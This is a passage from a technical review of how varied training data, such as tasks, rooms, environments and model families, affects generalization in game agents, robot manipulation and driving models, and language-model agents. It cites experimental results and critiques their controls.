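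The agent's failures show the limits of the variety in its training. Its training landscapes never contained a pit without an exit, and in hand-written tasks with a chasm, it walked in and got stuck. Training worlds always had ramps, yet the agent once built one from a loose slab to reach a higher floor. It failed when it had to build several. It also failed to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor, though it learned an easy version of this task with 30 minutes of further training.

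### Adapting to hidden rules

Two years later, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, also varied the rules of the world. In its version of XLand, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The program generates such rules for each task and often hides some of them from the agent. The agent, called AdA, gets several attempts at a task and remembers earlier ones, so it can experiment first and then use what it found. Its network doesn't change between attempts, so any learning during the test has to happen in its memory, by a method it acquired in training.

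The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and on 30 single-player tasks written by hand. With more attempts, AdA scored higher on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as people did, although the people reported lag in the game that may have lowered their scores.

The researchers also varied the number of training tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially the ones they found hardest, and the larger of the two networks gained more. The smaller pool reuses the same 4,000 worlds, so it has much less variety than its size suggests. This may be why 200 million tasks weren't enough, even though 10,000 levels were enough for Procgen.

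This comparison used one agent per condition, which the team justified by saying it had seen only small differences between repeated runs. As with the first XLand agent, choosing tasks of suitable difficulty worked much better than drawing them uniformly. Adaptation also depended on the architecture. A network with an older kind of memory failed to adapt across attempts, but adding a mechanism for looking back at stored experience recovered most of the best design's performance.

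AdA failed at a hand-written task called Spacer Tool, which people could solve. The task required using one object to move another, which is simple for people but almost never comes up in XLand, even across 25 billion tasks.

Adding rules may be a more valuable kind of variety than adding tasks. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways to expand an agent's experience: more recordings of the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and more environments with different rules. They argue that only the last prepares an agent for a world that works differently. To measure how much two environments *E* and *E*′ differ, they propose letting an agent act in both for *H* steps and comparing what happens:

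d(*E*, *E*′) = max over π of D[P(*z*₁…*z*_H | π, *E*), P(*z*₁…*z*_H | π, *E*′)].

Here π is a way of acting, *z* is a record of what the agent saw, did and received as feedback, and D is a distance between probability distributions. If d is zero, the agent can't tell the environments apart by any allowed way of acting, however different their code. This is a sensible way to avoid counting duplicates, but repainting the walls also changes what the agent sees, so a large d doesn't guarantee that the rules differ in any way that matters. Zhang and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment. AdA's results support it only indirectly, because the AdA team didn't compare adding rules with adding an equal amount of other kinds of variety.

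### Worlds made by generative models

The variety in all these simulators is limited by the programs people wrote to produce it. A *world model* may relax this limit. It is a neural network that has learned, largely from video, to generate what an agent would see after each action. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a traditional simulator depends on a library of hand-made objects and hand-written behavior, while a world model trained on internet data could in principle cover a much broader range of scenes. Of the 200 papers surveyed, 46 present diversity as a main contribution.

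Some researchers use generated worlds only as a test. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) took an agent that explores scans of real building interiors and placed it in two AI-generated worlds, a hobbit village and a spaceship. The agent explored both sensibly, with two collisions in one and three in the other over 256 steps. This is encouraging, but two worlds are a very small sample, and avoiding collisions is a basic skill.

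*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. It learned from three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, mostly by imitating recordings of human players. The team tested it in games it had not trained on, such as Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, and in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, a DeepMind world model, generated from text or images. The team reports that the agent generalized to these worlds and came much closer to human performance than its predecessor.

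SIMA 2 can also practice without human players. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts, which become new training data. In an experiment with Genie 3, practice in generated urban worlds raised the agent's scores on most tasks in generated natural worlds, where it had not practiced. The improvement might have come from a general skill at navigation, or from familiarity with Genie's controls and the peculiarities of its images, which both kinds of world share.

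It is harder to say how much the variety of games contributed to SIMA 2's broader success. The agent is a Gemini model, which had learned from a vast amount of web data before it played any of the games. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see how much that knowledge would help, since the web is full of material about the game. ASKA, which came out in 2024, is a better test of unfamiliar content, but it still involves gathering, crafting and building, as several of the training games do. A controlled test would keep the pretrained model and the amount of practice fixed and change only the number of worlds, as Cobbe and colleagues did with levels.

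## Robots and vehicles in new places

Roboticists have run something close to that controlled test in real rooms. Their robots mostly learn by imitation. A person performs a task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images. Recording these performances, called *demonstrations*, takes human time, and nobody can randomize a real kitchen the way designers randomize a simulated one, so it matters whether roboticists record the next hundred in the same kitchen or in new ones.

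### One task in many rooms

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a portable hand-held gripper, then ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. They studied two tasks most closely. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad. Testers scored each step from 0 to 3 and ran the models in shuffled order so they didn't know which one they were scoring.

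The team trained models on between 1 and 32 settings, each a different place with its own object, and varied how many of the roughly 110 demonstrations from each setting they used. They then tested the models in eight new places, with two new objects in each. Because they varied both numbers, their results show the effect of variety when the total number of demonstrations is fixed. The models in this table were all trained on about 450 demonstrations, and the scores are percentages of the maximum.

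| Settings | Demonstrations per setting | Pouring | Placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 59% | 39% |
| 8 | about 55 | 64% | 57% |
| 16 | about 28 | 77% | 75% |
| 32 | about 14 | 77% | 85% |

With four settings, doubling the demonstrations in each from 55 to 110 changed both scores by less than a point.

The shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − *S*, shrank roughly as a power of the number of settings *N*:

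1 − *S* ≈ β · *N*^(−α).

Fitting this line to the team's scores gives the following values of α.

| What was new in the test | Pouring | Placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.68 |

With α = 0.70, doubling the number of training objects removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall, since 2^(−0.70) ≈ 0.62. With α = 0.47, doubling the number of places removes about 28%. Each value comes from only six points, so the differences between them may not mean much. Lin and colleagues extrapolate that the mouse task would need 1,191 settings to reach a score of 99%, but they did not test this.

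Scores followed no such law as the number of demonstrations grew. In a separate experiment with 16 places and four objects in each, the pouring score was 48% with 64 demonstrations, 76% with 200, and 73% with 6,400. Once there were 16 places, adding objects within each place also helped little. The team therefore recommends collecting data in as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

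The researchers tested this advice on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. When trained on data from 32 settings, the robot succeeded in 85 to 92.5% of trials on each of the four tasks in new places with new objects. Success varied by place, and pouring worked only 40% of the time in one of the eight test places.

This is very direct evidence for variety, but a new table with a new bottle on it is more like a new Procgen level than a new domain. The robot, its camera and the task never changed, and the coaster was always about 10 cm to the right of the mug.

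The model also had experience beyond the 32 rooms, because it processed images with DINOv2, which had already been trained on a huge collection of pictures. When the team trained the same network from scratch, the pouring score fell from 90% to 3%. A smaller version of DINOv2 scored 66%. So a few dozen rooms were enough for a large network pretrained on images, but an untrained one would probably have learned very little from them.

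### Household chores in unfamiliar homes

Cleaning a kitchen takes many steps, and no one can collect training data in every kitchen. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. It is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Given "clean the bedroom", it first writes the next step, such as "pick up pillow", and then produces the movements for that step.

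The team had about 400 hours of demonstrations from such robots in about 100 homes, but these made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots and the web.

To measure the effect of variety, they trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of unique samples, so training on fewer locations did not mean training on less data. They tested the models in mock homes that were not in the training data, on four chores: putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

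They also trained a control model on data from the test homes, and the 104-location model performed about as well. This comparison is more useful than a raw score because it shows how much of the remaining failure was due to unfamiliar surroundings. Apparently little of it was, since the control model made about as many mistakes.

Training in more locations also helped the robot pick out the object named in an instruction. The team put five objects on a counter, with the right one farther away than the others, so a robot that couldn't understand the instruction would choose correctly about 20% of the time. The robot improved faster on new examples of familiar kinds of object than on unfamiliar kinds, such as a funnel or safety goggles.

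The number of locations understates how many places the training data covered, because all the versions, including the 3-location model, had already learned from fixed robot arms in many other homes. Without any such earlier training, a model trained on the 104 locations did much worse, and so did one trained on the test homes. The team then removed the other sources of data one at a time.

| Data removed | Result |
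|---|---|
| Fixed arms in many homes | Significantly worse at chores and at following instructions |
| Various robots in laboratories | Significantly worse at both |
| Both of these | Worse still at chores |
| Web images and text | No significant change on chores overall, but significantly worse with unfamiliar kinds of object |
| People's step-by-step verbal instructions | Significantly worse when the model had to plan the steps of a chore |

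Each source seems to have helped with what it contained. Web images show funnels and safety goggles, which the household demonstrations lacked, but they don't show how to grip a plate. The benefit is therefore partly what this report calls coverage. Removing a source also reduces the number of examples, so those tests don't isolate the effect of variety. The experiment with locations is better evidence, although it tested only one kind of diversity.

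When tested in three real homes instead of mock ones, the robot consistently made progress on its chores. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

### Scenes, skills, bodies and demonstrators

Robot data can vary in at least four ways, and Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, found that they are not equally useful. The team started from AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations by one type of two-armed robot. They drew three training sets from it, each with 10% of the data:

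- A random 10% of the scenarios, such as a kitchen counter or dining table, which limits the variety of scenes.
- The 10% of tasks most relevant to the tests, which limits the variety of skills.
- A random 10% of the demonstrations of every task, which keeps both kinds of variety.

They trained a model on each set, gave all three the same further training on four test tasks, and scored them on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46. The third set produced the highest score even though a smaller share of its demonstrations covered the skills the tests needed (59%, compared with 71% in the second). Training on the whole collection, ten times as much data, raised the score to 0.58. Choosing a varied tenth instead of a tenth of the scenarios therefore improved the score about as much as going from that varied tenth to the whole collection.

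With added visual distractions, the varied set led the scene-limited set by 0.13 and the skill-limited set by 0.09. With new objects and surroundings, the leads were 0.13 and 0.08. Shi, Chen and colleagues conclude that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills under distribution shift. This is plausible, but their comparison favors that conclusion. They chose tasks for the skill-limited set to suit the tests but chose scenarios for the scene-limited set at random, so the relevance of the chosen tasks may have made up for some of the missing skills.

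Variety of robot bodies seems less important. The team compared two versions of the same model, one trained on AgiBot World, which has only one type of robot, and the other on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of datasets from 22 types. It then trained both further on a simulated arm of a type that appears in OXE but not in AgiBot World. The OXE model did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were level with 250, and the AgiBot World model did better with more. On a different real robot, the AgiBot World model also averaged 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the OXE model.

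The two collections differ in much more than the number of bodies, including how consistently people recorded them, so the result is, as Shi, Chen and colleagues say, an existence proof that a model can adapt to a new body without having trained on many. It doesn't contradict Black and colleagues' finding that performance fell when they removed other robots' data. That data also included other homes and tasks, which may have been what helped.

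Differences between human demonstrators can hurt a robot's performance. Suppose two people move a bottle along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. The model has to predict a fixed number of future movements from each image, so nearly identical images come with two different right answers. The team trained a small network to predict the typical speed for a given view, then stretched or compressed the demonstrations to match it. They kept differences in the path, because passing an obstacle on either side is a legitimate strategy. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much data.

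Varying the tablecloth can teach a robot to ignore it, because what the robot sees changes while the right movement stays the same. Differences in a demonstrator's pace don't teach the robot to ignore anything, because they change the movement itself for no visible reason.

### Why pooled datasets can teach shortcuts

Models trained on OXE often generalize poorly, even though it pools over a million demonstrations from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three such models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of OXE, evidently because the scene influenced them more than the instruction did.

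Their explanation is that each dataset in the pool is narrow and that the datasets barely overlap. They measured the visual diversity of a dataset as

1 / E[exp(−*t*‖*x* − *x*′‖²)],

where *x* and *x*′ are a vision network's descriptions of the first images in two randomly chosen demonstrations, E is the average over such pairs, and *t* sets how similar two images must be to count as close. The measure is large when most pairs look different. OXE's component datasets scored far below ordinary image collections. When the team plotted the images by similarity, the robot datasets formed separate islands, while ordinary image collections mingled.

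If one laboratory films only spoons from the left and another films only cans from the right, the camera angle predicts the task. Let *u* be what determines the right movement, such as the instruction and the object's position, and let *v* be something irrelevant, such as the angle. Xing and colleagues measure the link between them by the normalized mutual information,

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / [*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)].

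*H* is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits. *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that knowing one variable provides about the other. *Ī* is 0 when the variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

Now pool two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no angles, and suppose that task and angle are independent within each. The angle then reveals which dataset an example came from and nothing else about the task, so *I* = 1 bit. The entropy of the task across the pool is 1 bit for the choice of dataset, plus the average entropy within the two datasets. The same goes for the angle. If *C* is the sum of all four entropies within the datasets, then *H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*) = 2 + *C*/2, and

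*Ī* = 2 / (2 + *C*/2) = 4 / (*C* + 4).

| Contents of each dataset | *C* | *Ī* |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one angle | 0 bits | 1 |
| Two tasks, two angles | 4 bits | 0.5 |
| Eight tasks, eight angles | 12 bits | 0.25 |

More variety within each dataset therefore weakens the correlation and makes the shortcut a smaller part of what there is to learn, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. *I* is 1 bit in every row, so even with eight tasks and eight angles in each dataset, a robot that recognizes the angle can rule out half of the sixteen tasks.

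Overlap between the datasets can remove it. If both laboratories used the same angles equally often, the angle would give no information about the dataset, and *I* would be zero however few angles there were. Partial overlap also helps. If each dataset in the first row of the table gained as many demonstrations of a shared third task as it already has, *I* would fall from 1 bit to 0.5 and *Ī* from 1 to 0.4, by the same definitions.

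Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera angle and object. When asked for the object from one set while using the camera angle from the other, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both angles raised success to 75%. These demonstrations included neither of the tested combinations, so the improvement was a gain in compositional generalization. Using an image generator instead to show each scene from the other camera's angle raised success to 55% without any new demonstrations.

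One simulation experiment trained three models on pairs of datasets. Each dataset in a pair had its own range of camera angles and its own set of object positions, and the test swapped these pairings. Widening the range of angles within each dataset made all three models rely less on the link between angle and position, as did moving the two ranges closer together. Varying the objects' positions helped the two models that received instructions, but not the one that worked from images alone.

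In another simulated test, more variety made generalization worse. When the team went from 2 camera angles to 10 but gave each task its own angle, one model's success on new pairings of task and angle dropped to zero. As with the red squares and yellow ellipses, two features always appeared together in training, so the model could use the angle to identify the task.

Xing and colleagues also cite π0.5 as support because, they say, it largely avoids OXE. This is doubtful, because Black and colleagues list OXE as part of their laboratory data, and the robot performed worse when they removed that data. But they left it out of the final phase of training. A fragmented pool may be useful early in training, as long as the model finishes on data without the same false links.

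### Robots that ignore their instructions

Models that score well on standard tests can still have such shortcuts. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many robot models succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while changing one thing at a time. π0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% when they moved the camera, and to 7% when they changed the arm's starting position. With new lighting or backgrounds, it fell only to about 79%.

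Rewording the instructions hurt performance comparatively little, but this was because the instructions had little influence to begin with. On one group of tasks, a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually carried on with the original task, because in training the scene alone had been enough to identify the task.

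Fei and colleagues suggest that diverse training makes models such as π0 more robust. Their results don't fit this well, since π0's performance dropped more than any other model's when the arm's starting position changed. The choice of sensors had a clearer effect. When the camera was moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with an additional wrist camera succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for a version without one.

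In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the neglect of language to an imbalance in the data. Each demonstration has many images and movements but only one instruction, so a network can learn most of what it needs from the images. π0.5 averaged 11% on a version of LIBERO that swaps the positions of objects or names a different object.

Their remedy is to train the part of the model that produces movements on images alone first, then add language. In simulated pick-and-place tests, this raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%, and with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings from 34% to 58%. The two versions had the same design, and the remedy required no new kind of experience, so part of the apparent shortage of variety may be a failure to use the variety already in the training data. Even so, the best version averaged only 27% on the altered LIBERO tasks.

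### Driving in one, two or three conditions

A self-driving car also has to cope with night, snow and unfamiliar streets. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested driving models in VISTA, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. They trained one model on rural roads on dry summer days, a second with summer nights added, and a third with daytime city streets added as well. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash for conditions the model was trained on.

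| Test condition | One condition | Two conditions | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, summer day (in all three training sets) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Country, fall day | 96.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Country, snowy winter day | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Country, summer night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| City, summer day | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| City, summer day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
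| City, summer day, rain, animals | 84.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 |

Training on night driving in the country raised the second model's daytime success on city streets by almost 10 points. This is the most interesting result, because the model's training included no more city driving than the first model's. But the second model did slightly worse than the first in the city in rain, and about 5 points worse at night with animals on the road, even though its training included night driving. The third model did much better in the rainy city, mostly because its training included the city.

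The smaller changes may be noise, because each test consisted of 100 episodes lasting less than seven seconds. The particular roads probably matter too. In the city, the first model did 20 points better in rain than in dry weather, which is hard to explain by the weather.

Pretraining on images helped more than adding training conditions. A small vision transformer that learned to drive from scratch averaged 57% success in unfamiliar conditions. A similar network that received its input from BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text from the web, reached 88.5%. BLIP-2 took more than two seconds per decision, too slow for driving on a road, but the much faster CLIP reached 86.4%. Architecture also mattered, since a convolutional network trained from scratch reached only 40%.

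Mallak and Maalouf also credit a larger number of recorded drives with a gain of 11.8 points, but they compared 5 drives in spring with 14 in summer. With 5 summer drives, the same network was only about 5 points behind the 14-drive version, so more than half of the gain came from the change of season.

### Robot models in late 2026

Robots have improved quickly since most of these experiments. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid from feet to fingertips and adapt to a new machine in a few hours. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor, a vision-language-action model that DeepMind calls its most capable, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. According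 to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026), DeepMind also designed it to learn faster and work more safely in unstructured surroundings.

Comparing successive releases of a model isn't enough to determine how much varied experience contributes. A new version of Gemini Robotics may differ from the last in its data, size and training method all at once. To measure the effect of variety, DeepMind would have to train the same model on an equal amount of narrower data and compare the results, as Black and colleagues did with data from homes.

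## Language models and software agents

Roboticists know which homes appear in their training data, so they can test a robot in a new one. Testing a large language model on something new is much harder because the model learns from much of the public web before anyone trains it to follow instructions or use software. Almost any question a researcher thinks of may resemble something the model has already read.

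### Why unfamiliar tests are hard to build

A model may do well on a benchmark that looks new by using knowledge it already has. In AgentClinic, a simulated clinic, a model interviews a patient, orders medical tests and makes a diagnosis. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) took cases that a model got right only some of the time and removed its ability to order tests. In 62 to 83% of these cases, depending on the model, its success rate didn't clearly fall. The models could often reach the diagnosis from what they already knew, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can investigate a case well.

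A test can also be unfamiliar to a software agent in several ways. *DIVE* lists five things that may change between training and test: the kind of task, the available tools, the combination of tools, the format for calling them, and whether actions have lasting effects. GAIA, a set of research questions and one of DIVE's tests, differs from the training data only in the kind of task and the combination of tools. The difference in the kind of task may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers showed the model that wrote their training tasks example questions from 22 benchmarks, including GAIA. The examples had no answers, but the training tasks may still resemble the test questions in form.

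One way around the problem is to invent a task and train a small model on nothing else. Another is to start from an already trained language model and compare different kinds of further training. The second approach can show that one kind of training helps more than another, but it can't show that the test was new to the model.

### Varying the instructions

*Instruction tuning* trains a model further on instructions paired with good responses, and developers hope this teaches it to follow instructions it has never seen. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) tested this with an invented task in which small networks learned to rewrite strings of characters by a replacement rule, such as changing every "ab" to "c". Each network learned from a million examples, but the number of different rules varied.

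Networks that learned fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule, while those that learned 1,000 or more always did, even when there were so many rules that each had only a handful of examples. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports the same threshold.

*Only-IF* (2024) added cases in which the rule didn't apply and the network had to leave the string unchanged. These cases made up most of the data, but networks still generalized after training on about 400 rules. They had learned to detect whether a rule applied as well as how to apply it.

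This is one of the cleanest results in favor of variety, because the networks had no earlier training and the test rules were new to them. However, the same program generated the training and test rules, as with Procgen's levels. A network that can apply any replacement rule may not be able to follow other kinds of instruction, and there is no reason to expect the threshold of 400 to hold for a large model trained on web text.

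Adding more types of training task can make large language models perform worse. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) studied how to adapt a language model to a specialized body of text with a fixed training budget. With neuroscience texts, one type of task canceled most of the gains from the other types on two of three reasoning tests. Training on one task could also improve performance on a second, while training on the second worsened performance on the first.

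The researchers measured these effects in trial runs and used them to choose a mixture for a particular test. At each of the smaller model sizes, a mixture based on only 24 runs did better than training on all the task types. But a mixture that suited one test did worse on others, and a new body of text required new measurements. As with image styles, variety is most useful when a developer doesn't know the test in advance.

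### More tasks or more environments

Zhang and colleagues distinguish *task scaling*, which adds tasks under the same rules, from *environment scaling*, which adds environments with different rules. A task *x* consists of a goal, some constraints, a starting situation and a test of success. An environment *E* consists of the available actions, how the world responds to them, what the agent sees and what feedback it receives. Task scaling therefore widens p(*x* | *E*), the range of tasks within one environment, while environment scaling widens p(*E*), the range of environments.

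For an agent that books flights, a request for a different city is a new task. An airline system with different commands, or one that requires a seat reservation before payment, is a new environment. The agent could learn to handle thousands of cities and still fail when the commands change.

The boundary between adding environments and adding tasks is not always clear. Zhang and colleagues count something as a new environment only if it has its own rules and agents can use it repeatedly. They classify InfiniteWeb as task scaling because the websites it generates support only the steps needed for their own tasks. *Agent-World* (2026), however, lists InfiniteWeb among methods for making environments.

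*Agent-World*, by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, is the largest of these experiments. Each of its 1,978 environments pairs a database with a set of software tools. A language model wrote the tools and searched the web for the data. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on increasing numbers of environments. Average accuracy across four test areas rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, then more slowly.

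This is weaker evidence for variety than it appears. The total gain is measured from the original Qwen3-8B, so it includes whatever the model learned from practicing with tools at all. The researchers also don't report holding the total amount of training data fixed as they added environments. Half of the rise in the average came from web search alone, where accuracy went from 7% to 47%.

The tests also resembled the training. Many of the environments started from descriptions of real tool servers, and one of the four test areas involved operating a database through such a server. Another was airline customer service, where the agent looked up and changed records. On other parts of the same benchmarks, the finished model's results ranged from a gain of 39 points in customer service for a shop to a loss of 7 points on one set of function calls. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of assistant tasks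 farther from the training data, it scored 30.5%, while the original model scored 25.6%.

DIVE is a better test of variety because it held the number of examples constant. Every version started from Qwen3-8B and trained for the same number of steps. Adding tools changes the actions available to an agent, so it is a form of environment scaling in Zhang and colleagues' terms. The table gives the average of ten scores on benchmarks outside the training set.

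| Training tasks | 12,000 examples | 48,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web research, 2 tools | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Finance, 174 tools | 21.9% | 27.0% |
| Four subject areas, 373 tools | 29.9% | 31.8% |

With 12,000 examples, going from finance alone to four areas added 8 points. Quadrupling the finance examples added 5, so quantity also helped somewhat, although the larger finance set also contained more combinations of tools. Quadrupling the web-research examples added much less, but this understates the usual benefit of quantity because those examples used only two tools.

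The benefit of variety was also uneven. With the number of examples fixed, training on four areas instead of one raised accuracy on GAIA from 32.0% to 50.5%, but on SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software, accuracy rose only from 10.9% to 12.5%. Training only on web research lowered the original model's SWE-bench score from 10.8% to about 4%.

### New generators, models and benchmarks

Detecting AI-written text is a simpler task in which researchers can withhold a whole family of language models from training. A detector can learn properties that AI-written text shares, or it can learn patterns specific to the models in its training data. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, trained detectors on 12,000 texts, with the AI-written ones coming from two, three, four or five model families, and then tested the detectors on a family absent from training.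 People wrote about half the texts in each family's collection, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | Unseen OPT: two families | Unseen OPT: five families | Unseen FLAN-T5: two families | Unseen FLAN-T5: five families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 83.2% | 54.7% | 64.5% |
| PECOLA | 70.1% | 81.1% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| SCRN | 69.2% | 76.1% | 53.6% | 57.8% |
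| BERT | 72.8% | 78.1% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| IT:CLUST | 69.4% | 68.4% | 53.1% | 53.6% |

Four of the five detectors improved on both unseen families. The fifth, IT:CLUST, hardly changed, so a model's design affects whether it can use the variety in its data. Pu and colleagues' own method tries to separate the signs of AI writing from the traits of each generator, while BERT, a standard text model, has no such mechanism. When trained on two families, their method was barely ahead of BERT on OPT, but when trained on five it was 5 points ahead.

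This experiment never varied the volume of text, so it does not test Pu and colleagues' conclusion that diversity matters rather than volume. In their main experiment, which added a sixth training family and more text, their method scored 89.1% on OPT, so volume may matter too. The choice of test family made a bigger difference than diversity or volume. With six training families, BERT recognized text from the EleutherAI family with 96.7% accuracy and text from FLAN-T5 with only 60.9%.

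Gill and colleagues found that one kind of variety helped and another didn't. They trained a network to predict whether an agent would complete its task, given a record of the agent's actions and the responses to them. For each new task, the network receives a few labeled successes and failures and classifies other attempts by which group they resemble more. They scored the network by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

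The records came from three language models on three benchmarks: customer service, function calling and AgentClinic. Trained on one model's records, the network scored 0.795 on average on the other models' records. Adding a second model's records raised this to 0.835, close to the score of about 0.86 for models whose records it had trained on. The second model added no new tasks, since all the models had attempted the same ones. Training length was also fixed, but the number of different records grew.

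Training on two benchmarks instead of one raised the average score on the remaining benchmark only from 0.72 to 0.73. The same network with random weights scored 0.77, so training on other benchmarks had made its predictions worse. The untrained network could score this well because its input came from a text model that had already learned to place similar passages close together.

The likely reason is that a second model attempts the same tasks in a different way, so the network can learn which differences are only stylistic. A new benchmark also changes what counts as success. But two benchmarks provide very little variety. The networks that rewrote strings learned nothing general from 200 rules, and stopping the experiment there would have led to the wrong conclusion that adding rules doesn't work.

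### Reinforcement learning on one kind of task

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each result and supplies the reward. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in four others. The table shows the change in score, in points, for the larger of their two models.

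| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft, crafting items | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI, a simple grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Transfer was greatest where the environments needed the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box.

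Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list, which would make this a shortcut like running to the end of a CoinRun level. But the same training raised their smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation. Hiding the list in some BabyAI episodes would test their conclusion directly.

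Training on an additional environment didn't always help. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but after further training on BabyAI it scored 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Agents trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order.

Other recent studies also find that transfer is limited and hard to predict:

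- In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), scores in unfamiliar environments fell during training while scores in the training domain rose.
- *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training on mathematics, coding or science improved the other two. Neither these nor practice at following instructions improved results on agent tasks.
- In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematics problems moved the scores of two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, in opposite directions on many other tasks. Adding coding problems helped with coding but not across the board.
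- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to build one kind of data structure, then tested them on a related kind that requires an extra operation. Little transferred, and even rewording the original problems in everyday language left only modest gains.

### Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks

Mixing tasks is a good way to prevent this kind of damage. *Vero* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using six categories of task. Training only on the captioning and instruction-following category lowered one model's scores in all five others, by 2 to 8 points. With the same amount of compute, a mixture of all six raised every score, by up to 4 points for that model and up to 5 for another. Every tested category was in the mixture, so this is a benefit of coverage.

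The company MiniMax gives a similar reason for mixing reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every stage of training. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), training a model on agent tasks alone risks making it forget its other abilities, and training it on one domain after another weakens its performance on the earlier ones. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting when they trained on environments in sequence. Training on all five environments together also worked well, but it left no unfamiliar environment to test on.

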